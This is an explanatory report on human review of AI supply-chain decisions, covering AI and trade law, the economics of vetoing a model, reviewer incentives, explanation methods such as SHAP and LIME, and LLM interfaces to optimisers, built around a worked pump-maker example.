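Article 14 does not yet apply, even to systems on the list. The Act originally set deadlines of August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and August 2027 for regulated products. *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026), an article by the AI vendor IntuitionLabs, gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

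The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, already in force, goes further than Article 14 in one respect. Its Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Only individuals have this right, so a foundry that loses an order because of a model's forecast cannot use it, but a self-employed machinist whom a model removes from a supplier list might be able to.

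### Forced labour and supplier checks

Laws against forced labour affect the choice of supplier far more than AI law does, because customs officers can stop the goods. The US Tariff Act of 1930 bans imports made wholly or partly with forced labour. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, whose import rule took effect in June 2022, officials presume that forced labour went into anything made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region, or by a company on a government list. An importer who wants an exception has to:

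- follow the government's guidance on due diligence and evidence;
- answer all of the customs agency's questions completely;
- show by clear and convincing evidence that no forced labour went into the goods.

The importer can argue instead that the goods have no connection with Xinjiang or a listed company, but it needs documents tracing them back through each stage of production. If the pump maker imported aluminium castings from supplier B, and B had bought metal smelted in Xinjiang, the presumption would cover the finished castings. The optimiser would not account for this, because it compared only prices and the cost of lateness.

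These laws require evidence about the goods but let the company choose how it decides. Software can collect the invoices, match them to shipments, flag the gaps and pick the supplier. But neither a model's low risk score nor a buyer's signature proves where the metal came from. A SHAP chart doesn't prove it either, because it only shows how much each input contributed to the score.

From 14 December 2027, the EU will ban the sale and export of products made with forced labour. Authorities will have to establish that a violation occurred. The regulation adds no due-diligence duties, but a separate EU directive will require very large companies to look for human rights and environmental harm in their supply chains and act on it. In 2026 the EU narrowed the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and postponed compliance to July 2029.

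Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act, as parliament passed it in 2021, comes closer to putting a person in charge. A company must decide who monitors its risk management, for example by appointing a human rights officer, and senior management must seek a report at least once a year. The company must also document what it does and keep the records for seven years. The officer supervises the system of checks, but the Act does not require anyone to approve individual orders.

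### Contracts made by software

An order that no human has seen can still bind an American company. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted in some form, covers electronic agents, its term for programs that act without an individual's review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what they did or reviewed the terms. A program and a person can also form one. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind.

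The model law applies only between parties that have agreed to deal electronically, though their conduct can show this agreement. It covers sales of goods, and an electronic record satisfies the usual rule that a sale for $500 or more needs something in writing. The pump maker's software could therefore order $46,000 of castings from supplier B's software without a paper signature or a person involved on either side.

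The official commentary treats the program as a tool, so whoever uses it is responsible for the results. The drafters had simple programs in mind, but they foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day let programs learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left courts room to interpret the definition to account for this. A company that lets an AI agent handle purchasing may still be bound by a bad contract, even if the agent did something unexpected.

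A company has little legal protection when its own purchasing program makes a mistake. Section 10 lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's program cancel the result under certain conditions, if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. A company whose own program orders 10,000 castings instead of 1,000 has no such right. It must rely on the general law of mistake, which helps mainly when the seller knew or should have known that something was wrong. An order ten times the usual size might meet that test, but one for 1,300 castings probably would not.

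The pump maker's rule that orders above $10,000 wait for the buyer's approval is thus an internal safeguard. If a fault lets a larger order go out without that approval, and supplier B has no reason to know about the limit, the pump maker will probably have to pay for the castings.

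## The theory of when a human's final say is worth its cost

No law requires the pump maker to have its buyer approve large orders, so the approval rule has to be worth its cost. A buyer who would do worse than the model if left to choose every supplier can still improve the results by overruling it on a few orders and leaving the rest alone. Whether overruling helps depends on which orders the buyer picks and how much the buyer's and the model's mistakes cost.

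### Reasons to keep a veto over a better model

The most common argument for a veto is private information, meaning relevant facts that the buyer has and the model lacks. For the 1,000 castings, the model estimated a 28% chance that supplier A would deliver late, so the optimiser recommended B, at an expected cost of $47,500. Suppose the buyer has heard about A's second furnace and correctly puts the chance at 15%. A's expected cost falls to $44,500, and the override saves $3,000 on average. Even if the model is far better than the buyer at interpreting delivery records, it may still get this order wrong because the furnace isn't in any of them.

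A company can weaken this argument by collecting the information. If news about furnaces often matters, the pump maker can ask its foundries for it every month and give it to the model. But somebody has to find out such things in the first place, and a buyer who cannot change an order has little reason to phone the foundry. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* warns that giving AI too much authority can reduce human motivation, so that investors, for example, research fewer alternatives.

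In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, Chen, Hu and Li (2022) studied how long human knowledge stays useful as a model gets more data. In their theory, a person sets a cap, and the company uses the cap or the algorithm's figure, whichever is lower. Suppose software recommends a petrol price of $5.10 a gallon, but the station manager knows that the station around the corner charges $4.80, so she caps the price at $5.00. The cap changes the price only when the algorithm's figure is higher, so its value depends on which of the two is closer to the best price in those cases.

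If the algorithm keeps improving with more data and the person's cap doesn't, the cap usually ends up adding nothing. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the algorithm averages past observations, and a cap is certain to help if its average squared error when set too low is at most half the algorithm's average squared error. With 100 times as much data, the cap would have to be ten times closer to the right answer to meet this condition. They found three exceptions, in which the algorithm lacks knowledge of the market, assumes the wrong kind of relationship, or learns from corrupted data. A cap of 2,000 castings would stop a mistaken order for 10,000, however many past orders the algorithm had learned from. The theory assumes fairly stable rules of thumb, though, so it is a weaker guide when a person is acting on fresh news about one supplier.

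Another argument is that the optimiser may have the wrong objective. Hosseini Dolatabad's *Why Supply Chains Still Need Humans in the AI Era* gives the example of fast fashion. A company that responds quickly to demand may have fewer unsold clothes in its shops but need to hold more fabric and spare capacity. This moves the waste to an earlier stage, where an optimiser won't count it unless a manager has included it in the objective.

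This is a better argument for letting people set the objective than for letting them veto orders. If the pump maker wants to keep two foundries in business for security, it can set a minimum share for each in the optimiser once, and nobody has to remember it on every order. A veto is more useful for goals that nobody has stated yet, since Lawless and colleagues found that people often notice a missing rule only when they see a plan that breaks it. But a veto also lets the buyer pursue goals that the company doesn't share, such as keeping a friendly supplier busy.

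A model may also be used in conditions that its data don't cover. Cohen and colleagues write that automated forecasting, replenishment and routing work well in steady conditions but falter in disruptions such as the COVID-19 pandemic, when a model trained on past data may amplify errors. People have no records of a new kind of disruption either, but a buyer can know that a port closed this morning, while the closure may not affect the model's advice until late deliveries show up in its data.

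Finally, companies want someone to hold responsible, which is useful if responsibility changes what that person does. De Chiara, Manna and Singh, in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, compared making developers liable for harm from an AI system's false output with making its operators liable. In their theoretical model, operator liability can be desirable only if it leads operators to monitor the system. By the same reasoning, making a buyer responsible for an order improves the order only if the buyer then checks it more carefully. Cohen and colleagues also ask who is accountable when a model's recommendations gradually get worse. Noticing that decline requires someone to watch the model over many orders, which is a different job from approving them one at a time.

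### The value of reviewing one decision

A simple formula puts these arguments on a common scale. The average value of having a person review a recommendation is

**e·c·L − (1 − e)·f·M − r**

where:

- e is the model's error rate;
- c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches;
- L is the loss avoided by catching one;
- f is the share of good recommendations that the reviewer overturns;
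- M is the cost of overturning one;
- r is the cost of the review itself.

An error here means the company could have made a better choice with what it or its staff knew at the time. A good recommendation can still turn out badly, for example if supplier B delivers late despite having only a 5% chance of doing so.

Suppose the pump maker reviews orders that commit it to new tooling, where mistakes cost more than on the order for 1,000 castings. The buyer catches 60% of the model's errors, and each catch saves $100,000. The buyer also overturns one in 18 of the model's good recommendations, which costs $60,000 each time, and spends $1,000 worth of time on each review.

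| Per order | Model wrong 10% of the time | Model wrong 4% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Losses avoided | $6,000 | $2,400 |
| Cost of overturning good advice | $3,000 | $3,200 |
| Cost of the review | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Net value of review | $2,000 gain | $1,800 loss |

The buyer is equally skilled in both columns, but the better model makes fewer errors for the buyer to catch and gives more good advice that the buyer might overturn. Review breaks even when e equals (f·M + r) / (c·L + f·M), which is about 6.8% here. At both error rates, overturning good advice costs at least three times as much as the buyer's time. If the buyer never overturned good advice, review would pay whenever the error rate was above 1.7%. The pump maker would therefore gain more from teaching the buyer when to accept the model's advice than from making reviews faster.

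The formula also shows why companies worry about rare, very large losses. If catching an error saves $1,000,000 instead of $100,000, review breaks even at an error rate of about 0.7%, so even a model that is right 99% of the time is worth checking. However, a company would find it hard to tell whether its model's error rate is above or below 0.7%. If it places 300 such orders a year, it would expect about two errors at the break-even rate, and a year with none or with four would be weak evidence either way.

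This calculation also assumes that the buyer still catches 60% of the errors. But on human oversight, *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) argues that rare outcomes are difficult to detect even in a representative sample. If the buyer caught only 5% of the million-dollar errors, the break-even rate would rise to 8.1%, higher than it was for the smaller loss. The paper also warns that people may react too slowly to prevent harm. This is more of a problem when a human is on the loop rather than in it, because an order that needs approval waits for the buyer.

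Disruptions raise e for a while, so a company may do better to review only then. Suppose the model is wrong 4% of the time in normal weeks and 30% of the time in the one week in ten when supply is disrupted. Reviewing every order loses about $150 per order on average. Reviewing only the orders in disrupted weeks gains about $14,700 per order reviewed, or nearly $1,500 per order averaged over all orders. To get this gain, someone has to recognise a disrupted week when it starts.

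*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) similarly divides the value of assisted decisions into two parts. The first is what the company would get if it carried out the system's recommendations directly and left people to decide the cases in which the system makes none. The second is the gain or loss from how people respond to the recommendations. A company can estimate the first part from suitable past records, but people's responses may change whenever the company changes how the system gives advice. The c and f in the review formula are therefore not fixed features of the buyer.

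### Advice that people follow only some of the time

Optimisers usually find the best plan on the assumption that somebody will carry out all of it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, examined what happens when people carry out only part. In their model, a person makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation at the next. At each step the person follows the advice with probability θ and otherwise falls back on habit. On average, the person's behaviour is

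**θ × advice + (1 − θ) × habit**

so θ is the person's adherence. For a single decision, the average result lies between what the advice would achieve and what the habit would achieve. Over a series it can be worse than both, because good advice may lead to a situation that the old habit handles badly. For example, the software might tell the pump maker to switch to a cheaper foundry overseas and order 12 weeks ahead. The buyer switches but then orders four weeks ahead, as was enough for the local foundry. The castings arrive eight weeks late, and the company would have done better without the advice.

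In the paper's numerical example, following the advice every time raises the return from 0.50 to 0.55. But a person who follows it less than 95% of the time does worse than one who ignores it completely, and at about 48% adherence the return falls to 0.27. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also prove that for any level of adherence between never and always, there is a problem in which partly following the advice does worse than ignoring it by any amount one chooses.

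They propose choosing the advice that gives the best result after allowing for the person's deviations. Such advice can't do worse than the person's habit, because the software can always recommend the habit. In the example, recommending the habit is best unless adherence exceeds 90%. Partial adherence can also help, because a mixture of the advice and the habit sometimes beats both when neither is the best possible plan.

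The basic model assumes that a person's deviations are unrelated to whether the advice is good in the case at hand. This fits a buyer who forgets the 12-week rule, but not one who orders late because the foundry has just offered castings from stock. Such private information is the main reason for having a veto. The method also requires an estimate of the person's habits and adherence. The paper extends the model to adherence that is uncertain or varies with the situation, but a company still needs some evidence about how its planners behave.

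### When overruling the model is risky for the reviewer

A buyer may knowingly follow bad advice because a mistake can hurt them more if they overrode the software. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this as an extra loss when a person goes against the software's recommendation and turns out to be wrong. The paper's main example is a judge who releases a defendant whom the software recommended jailing. If the defendant commits another crime, the judge is in more trouble than if the software had recommended release.

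The pump maker's choice between A and B shows the effect. Ordering from A, the risky option, makes sense for the company if A's chance of lateness is below 25%. The buyer believes it is 15%, so the company would want an override. But suppose a late delivery after an override would hurt the buyer's career as much as losing another $30,000. For personal reasons, the buyer should then choose A only if its chance of lateness is below 12.5%. At 15%, the buyer follows the model and orders from B despite knowing about the furnace. This costs the company $3,000 on average.

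In the model, people follow recommendations more often as this personal loss grows, and the company's results get worse or at best stay the same. The effect is largest in uncertain cases, because a person who is sure of the answer doesn't fear making a mistake. In some settings, giving any recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none. The responsibility argument therefore carries a risk, since punishing people for failed overrides may make them approve everything. Experiments described by Cohen and colleagues suggest that managers tend to blame people for rejecting AI advice, even when the rejection was correct.

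If buyers are afraid to overrule "order from B", the company can set the software to recommend B less often, or to make no recommendation when the two suppliers are close and let the buyer decide. Withholding the recommendation also withholds some information, but it leaves the buyer with no advice to contradict. The castings order, where the suppliers differ by only $900, would be a good candidate for this approach.

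The theory assumes that the person otherwise shares the company's goals and combines the advice correctly with other information. The second assumption often fails. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study in which radiologists gave too little weight to an AI tool's predictions and overlooked that they and the tool often used the same information. A buyer may count supplier A's late delivery last month twice, once from memory and once through a high risk score based partly on it. Removing the fear of blame would not correct this mistake.

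### Why the reviewer may never learn which is better

A buyer may not learn from experience when to trust the model, even without any prejudice against machines. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows how this can happen to a person who supervises a machine on repeated high-stakes tasks, such as deciding whether to take a biopsy. The person finds out whether the machine was right only after deciding to act, a problem called verification bias. If the doctor takes no biopsy, there is no test result to compare with the machine's advice.

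The reviewer in the model updates beliefs rationally from the results that do arrive. Even so, under some conditions the reviewer never stops hesitating, and regularly overrules the machine without ever ignoring it completely. The reviewer may also come to believe, wrongly, that the machine is better. *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, a summary from the researchers' own business school, ESMT Berlin, therefore cautions that systematic overriding may reflect a lack of evidence about whether the machine deserves more trust, rather than algorithm aversion.

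Choosing a new supplier works in much the same way. If the model recommends an unfamiliar foundry and the buyer refuses, the company never sees how that foundry would have performed, so the buyer gets no sign if the refusal was a mistake. The company may therefore be unable to estimate f in the review formula from its ordinary records, even though overturning good advice was the largest cost of review when the model was wrong 4% of the time.

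The result depends on outcomes staying hidden when the person doesn't act. Demand forecasting is different because the company later sees what it sold whichever forecast it used, unless it ran out of stock, so it can score the planner and the model on the same weeks. The theory also assumes that the reviewer tries to get each case right and doesn't take risks to learn. A company could experiment where mistakes do little harm. For example, the pump maker might place small trial orders with a random selection of the foundries its buyer would have refused, and see how many deliver on time.

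### The cost of keeping a reviewer attentive

In the formula, r is a fixed cost, but careful review may become more expensive as the model improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School made this argument in 2025 and called the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. When errors are rare, a careful reviewer and one who approves everything produce nearly the same results, so a company that pays for results has to pay a great deal to make careful review worth the reviewer's effort.

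Suppose that checking an order carefully takes effort that the buyer values at $60, and that the company can't see whether the buyer does it. The company offers a bonus for every order that turns out right. For simplicity, suppose the buyer never overturns good advice. If the model is wrong 10% of the time and careful checking catches 60% of the errors, checking raises the chance of a bonus by six percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $60 / 0.06, or $1,000, to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 4% it must be at least $2,500, and at 1% at least $10,000. The company would pay it on nearly every order, since most orders are right without any checking.

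*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalises the result. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs and the reviewer is indifferent to risk, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Under more elaborate schemes based only on accuracy, the payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero, although the lower limit the paper proves for it rises more slowly.

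Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists three ways a rational company might respond: limit or delay its use of advanced AI, let the AI run alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. By the paper's argument, the third option makes sense if the worse system's extra errors cost the company less than keeping people attentive to the better one would. Wharton also suggests that a company benefits from AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know where to look for errors. If the pump maker's model did badly only on new pump designs, the buyer could check those orders and let the rest through unchecked.

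Yin and colleagues propose that the company change a small share of recommendations to ones it knows are wrong and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. If 5% of the pump maker's orders contained a planted error, a bonus of $2,000 would be enough, because careful checking would earn the buyer 0.05 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $60 per order. That average cost doesn't depend on how rarely the model itself is wrong.

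The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the buyer will learn to spot the tests and check everything else less carefully. They are also better for testing whether the buyer is paying attention than whether the buyer has private information. The pump maker can plant a wrong price or an impossible delivery date, but it can't easily test whether the buyer would have heard about a second furnace.

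The paradox depends on the company being unable to observe effort. If the buyer's main check is a phone call to the foundry, the company can ask for a note of the call and pay for it directly. In Yin and colleagues' version, pay also can't fall below zero. A $10,000 fine for each missed error would motivate the buyer at the 1% error rate without a large bonus, but few people would accept those terms. The threat of dismissal works somewhat like a fine, and it may also make the buyer afraid to overrule the model.

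An AI reviewer's checking can depend on how many errors it expects, even though it needs no bonus. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a reviewer of AI-written drafts containing figures from companies' financial statements. The model could look up one line of a statement at a time. When told the true error rate, it checked more as that rate rose, though not in the way the paper's theory predicted. It caught about a third of the planted errors with one look-up and all of them with nine. The review formula treats the error rate and the share of errors caught as separate numbers, but the test shows that the second may depend on the first even for software. It is not direct evidence about people.

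## How the influence of each factor is calculated and shown

A buyer who has to approve an order can judge whether the factors on the screen make sense, which is quicker than phoning the foundry, but the buyer has to know what each factor's number means. Several methods produce these numbers, and two methods can rank the same model's factors differently even when both calculations are correct.

### Models that add and models that multiply

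In some models, each factor's influence can be calculated directly from the model's formula. A linear model, for example, multiplies each factor by a fixed weight and adds the results. Suppose such a model predicts delay in days and gives a weight of 0.5 to the number of late deliveries a supplier made last year. Supplier A made eight and the average supplier made two, so A's record adds 0.5 × (8 − 2) = 3 days to the average prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives the general formula, which multiplies a factor's weight by the difference between its value and its average. This formula assumes that the factors are independent.

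Demand models often multiply the effects of factors instead of adding them. Suppose the pump maker normally sells 1,000 small pumps a month, summer raises sales by 20% and a promotion raises them by 50%. The forecast is 1,000 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 1,800. The promotion adds 500 pumps to normal sales but 600 to summer sales, and the difference of 100 comes from the two factors acting together. It is therefore unclear how many of the extra 800 pumps the screen should credit to the promotion.

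The software can avoid the problem by showing only the percentages. It can also split the 100 pumps equally, crediting 250 to summer and 550 to the promotion. Dividing the 800 in proportion to the logarithms of the multipliers gives almost the same answer, 248 and 552. Most modern forecasting models contain many such interactions, so a display that assigns an amount to each factor needs a rule for dividing their combined effects.

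### Rankings over many orders

One way to rank factors over many orders is *permutation importance*. An analyst measures the model's average error on 5,000 past orders, shuffles the column for recent lateness so that each order gets another order's figure, and measures the error again. If the error rises from 8 points to 12, recent lateness has an importance of 4 points.

Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, mention a similar approach called ablation, which compares the model with one trained without the factor. Shuffling and ablation can give different results. Suppose the model relies on lateness over the past three months, but lateness over six months would predict nearly as well. Shuffling the three-month figure makes the model much less accurate, while a new model trained without that figure is almost as accurate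 as the original.

Shuffling also creates cases that make no sense. *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives an example from bicycle-hire records. Shuffling only the weekday column leaves one row with a Wednesday marked as a non-working day. The model was not trained on such cases, so its errors on them can be large, and correlated factors can look more important than they are.

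A *partial dependence plot* shows whether a factor raises or lowers the prediction, which permutation importance doesn't. To draw one for order size, the software sets the size of every past order to 100 castings, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for 200, 300 and so on. According to *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, in the manual for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, this method also assumes that the factors are independent and creates "absurd data points" when they aren't.

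An average curve can also hide opposite effects. If large orders cause delays at small foundries but get priority at big ones, the curve may be flat. Individual conditional expectation curves avoid this by drawing a separate line for each order. Mehdiyev and Fettke (2020), in *Local Post-Hoc Explanations for Predictive Process Monitoring in Manufacturing*, chose these curves, along with Shapley values, for production experts at a tool and fixture maker. The model was a neural network that predicted whether a part would pass inspection, and the experts cared more about judging single predictions than understanding the network. Because the data were partly artificial, the paper demonstrates the display but does not establish whether it helped the experts.

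### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which the draft Annex 22 names alongside SHAP. To explain the prediction for supplier A's order, the software would:

1. create several thousand imaginary orders by randomly changing some of the factors;
2. run the model on each of them;
3. give more weight to the imaginary orders that most resemble the real one;
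4. fit a linear model with only a few factors to the results, and display its weights.

This method works with any model because the software only needs to run the model. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that 5,000 variations took under three seconds on a laptop for a model of 1,000 decision trees.

LIME also exposed a bad model that sorted online messages into those about atheism and those about Christianity. The model got 94% of the test messages right, so a person who saw only that score would have had little reason to distrust it. LIME showed that the model relied on words with no connection to either subject, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

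LIME's numbers are less certain than they look. It generates the imaginary orders at random, so a second run can give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. A linear model also fits badly where predictions change abruptly. If A's risk jumps once an order exceeds 900 castings, a line fitted around 1,000 may show a gentle slope that doesn't exist anywhere in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the linear model fits and showing users that estimate. Lundberg and Lee also point out that under LIME's usual weighting, the amounts may not add up to the prediction.

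### Shapley values for supplier A's 28%

Shapley values always add up to the difference between a model's prediction and its baseline. The display in the earlier example attributed A's 28% to recent lateness, order size and spare capacity. Suppose the pump maker now uses a simpler model with three factors: congestion at the port where A's castings arrive, A's recent lateness, and order size. The table gives the model's prediction for each set of known factors.

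| Known factors | Predicted chance of lateness |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Port congestion | 16% |
| Recent lateness | 18% |
| Order size | 11% |
| Port congestion and recent lateness | 26% |
| Port congestion and order size | 17% |
| Recent lateness and order size | 20% |
| All three | 28% |

Port congestion raises the risk by 6 percentage points, from 10% to 16%, if the software adds it first, but by 8 points, from 18% to 26%, if the software has already added recent lateness. The Shapley value is a factor's average contribution over every possible order, and three factors can be added in six orders.

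| Sequence | Port congestion | Recent lateness | Order size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion, lateness, size | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Congestion, size, lateness | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Lateness, congestion, size | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Lateness, size, congestion | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Size, congestion, lateness | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Size, lateness, congestion | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **7.0** | **9.5** | **1.5** |

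The three averages add up to 18 points, the difference between 10% and 28%. The general formula for factor i is

**φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T with i) − v(T) ]**

where n is the number of factors, T is a set of factors that doesn't include i, |T| is the number of factors in T, and v(T) is the prediction when only the factors in T are known. The sum runs over every such set. The first bracket is the share of sequences in which exactly the factors in T come before i. For port congestion, the calculation is ⅓ × 6 + ⅙ × 8 + ⅙ × 6 + ⅓ × 8 = 7.

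Lundberg and Lee call the results SHAP values. They list three properties that a fair division should have: the amounts add up to the prediction, a missing factor gets zero, and a factor's amount never falls if the model changes so that the factor contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Only the Shapley division has all three, which is a good reason to prefer it to other ways of dividing a prediction, though a weaker reason to think a buyer needs the prediction divided at all.

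The method has two practical difficulties. First, three factors have eight combinations, but 30 have more than a billion, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of combinations or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model. Second, most models cannot run with a factor missing. To get the 16% for "port congestion only", the software has to fill in A's lateness and order size, usually with averages or with values from other orders. Several of the method's failures come from filling in these values.

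Shapley values can also rank factors across many cases. Senoner and colleagues, working with a Hitachi ABB chip factory, combined the values of all the measurements for each production process. They could then rank processes by how much each contributed to the variation in quality, which was more useful for planning improvements than a list of single measurements.

### Where attributions go wrong

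Correlated factors can drop in the ranking because the points are split among them. Suppose the pump maker's analyst replaces A's recent lateness with two nearly identical figures, one for the past three months and one for the past six. The prediction is still 28%. If the software treats knowing either figure as knowing both, each gets 4.5 points, port congestion gets 7.3 and order size gets 1.7. Congestion now ranks first, although nothing about the supplier or the port has changed. Showing the two lateness figures as one group, with 9 points, would prevent this misunderstanding.

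The software could instead vary the two figures independently, as many tools do to save computing. But then it runs the model on suppliers that were often late over three months but hardly ever late over six, a combination that may be impossible. The model's predictions for such suppliers are unreliable, yet they count as much in the average as the others.

In *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis*, Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues (2025) looked for the measurements, out of 23,498, that were most relevant to a defect found in about half of 572 semiconductor wafers. They object that Shapley values average over production routes that cannot exist, such as forming a pattern without etching. Their method instead takes the measurements in production order and credits each one with the change in the prediction when it becomes known. At each step, it fills in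 the later measurements using wafers from the same lots.

*Wafer Defect Root Cause Analysis with Partial Trajectory Regression* (Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues, 2025) applied a related method to 787 wafers. For one bad wafer, the predicted defects made two large jumps, both where the wafer had waited unusually long at a machine. An engineer can investigate those waits, whereas a contribution calculated partly from impossible routes would be hard to act on.

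However, a fixed sequence favours whichever factor comes last. At the pump maker, A's record of lateness exists before the buyer sets the order size, and the ship reaches the congested port after that. This sequence gives lateness 8 points, order size 2 and congestion 8. Lateness and congestion now tie because the later factor gets all the credit for their joint effect. The method avoids impossible combinations but, unlike the Shapley average, doesn't share that credit evenly.

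The choice of baseline matters just as much. The 18 points explain why A's order is riskier than the average order across all suppliers. A buyer who has used A for years may instead want to know why this order is riskier than A's other orders. If A's usual orders have the same recent lateness, the baseline is 18%, which leaves only 10 points to explain. Port congestion gets 8, order size gets 2, and lateness gets nothing. Both displays are correct, but a buyer who doesn't know which baseline the software used may conclude from the first that A's lateness is the main problem, or from the second that it is irrelevant.

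Attributions also explain the prediction, not the result. If supplier B delivers late despite a predicted risk of 5%, a Shapley display can only divide the difference between 5% and 10% among the factors. It doesn't show why the castings were late. Miyaguchi and colleagues mention this as a weakness for diagnosing defects, where engineers usually start from something that went wrong.

People may also mistake an attribution for a cause. In the subscription example from Dillon and colleagues, reporting bugs was correlated with renewal but didn't cause it. Senoner and colleagues addressed this risk by using SHAP values to choose which processes to improve, then running a field experiment to test whether the improvements worked.

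### Why the optimiser chose this plan

Attributions don't explain an optimiser's plan, but the limits on the plan often do.

Suppose lateness doesn't matter and the pump maker can split its order for 1,000 castings, but A can make only 600. The cheapest plan is to buy 600 from A at $40 and 400 from B at $46, for a total of $42,400. A's capacity is a *binding constraint*, meaning that the plan uses all of it and would be cheaper with more. One more casting from A would replace one from B and save $6, which is the *shadow price* of A's capacity. If B can make 700 castings, its capacity isn't binding and has a shadow price of zero. The buyer now knows that it is worth paying A up to $6 extra per casting for overtime, and that there is no reason to ask B for more capacity.

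Shadow prices hold only within a range. In this example, the $6 applies to the next 400 castings from A. After that, B supplies nothing, so more capacity at A has no value. Shadow prices can also fail when the plan involves whole-number decisions. If B sells only in batches of 100, the company still has to buy four batches until A makes 100 extra castings, so the first 99 save nothing and the hundredth saves $600.

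Analysts have long had to assemble this information by hand. Fellahi describes how they collect shadow prices, valid ranges and conflicting constraints from different places, depending on their solver and modelling language. This is one reason a planner would usually have to ask a specialist.

For large changes or whole-number decisions, the reliable method is to run the optimiser again. The software changes an input, such as supplier A's price, to answer a "what if" question, and forces the rejected choice into the plan to answer a "why not" question. If the buyer asks why the software didn't originally recommend supplier A, it runs the optimiser again with A required and finds an expected cost of $48,400 instead of $47,500. The buyer can then weigh the extra $900 against anything the model doesn't include.

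Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, look for the rules that block a user's alternative. Their software adds the alternative as a requirement and requires the new plan to be at least as good as the old one. If no plan can meet every requirement, the software finds a minimal conflicting set, in which dropping any single requirement would end the conflict. If some plan does meet them all, the user's alternative was just as good.

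In one example, a student asks why a university timetable doesn't put a programming course in semester 4. The conflicting set contains eight reasons, including that two later courses require it, that those courses don't run in the autumn, and that a compulsory course depends on them. No single rule excludes semester 4, so a ranked list of factors would have explained very little.

For project schedules, which resemble production schedules, this analysis took a median of 3.3 seconds, compared with 31.2 seconds to make the schedule. Finding the smallest change that would alter the plan remains much harder. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) proves this for whole-number problems, even when all the inputs that may change are in a single constraint. A company can therefore expect quick answers to "why not A?" more often than to "what is the smallest change that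 would make A win?"

### Asking the optimiser in plain English

In the Microsoft system that Li and colleagues built, a language model translates questions into code for planners who cannot write constraints themselves. For the coffee company's question about supplier 1 and roastery 2, it writes a line of code that sets shipments between them to zero. Another part of the system checks the code before the optimiser runs again, and sends it back if it fails. The company's data can stay in its own database and solver because the language model only has to write the code.

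To measure the 93% accuracy reported in 2023, Microsoft's researchers grouped similar questions into sets, usually of 10 to 30, and GPT-4 passed a set only if it answered every question correctly. That standard was strict, but the instructions made the test easier by including ten solved examples from the same set. Accuracy fell to 84% with ten examples from other sets and to 59% with no examples, so the system did best on questions its builders had anticipated.

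Microsoft uses the system to supply servers to its data centres. An optimiser chooses which hardware supplier will meet each request, when the servers arrive and where they go. Planners confirm the plan or override parts of it. Before the system was introduced, answering one what-if question could take more than three operators and an engineer. In *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions*, Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues (2025) report an accuracy of around 90% in use and estimate that planners save about 23% of the time they spend investigating the plan. In the magazine version, *How Generative AI Improves Supply Chain Management*, Menache, Pathuri and colleagues (2025) report that decision time fell from days to minutes. Several of these researchers work for Microsoft.

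Simchi-Levi and colleagues say that planners can use the tools "without human-in-the-loop". They apparently mean that no engineer is needed between the planner and the optimiser, since the planner still makes the decisions.

At 90% accuracy, a planner who asks 20 questions a week can expect about two wrong answers. Some will be obvious because the code fails, but Li and colleagues also saw code that ran smoothly and was completely wrong, for example because it had matched the wrong name. Vague questions also cause errors. If a planner asks whether a delivery can come "fifteen days earlier", that could mean earlier than today, than the planned date or than the deadline, and the model may use the wrong one. Displaying the new constraint in words, such as "shipments from supplier 1 to roastery 2 = 0", would let the planner catch many of these mistakes.

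Accuracy also depends on the kind of question. *OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar system on 172 questions about 24 optimisation models, from supply chains to oil refineries.

| Type of question | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|
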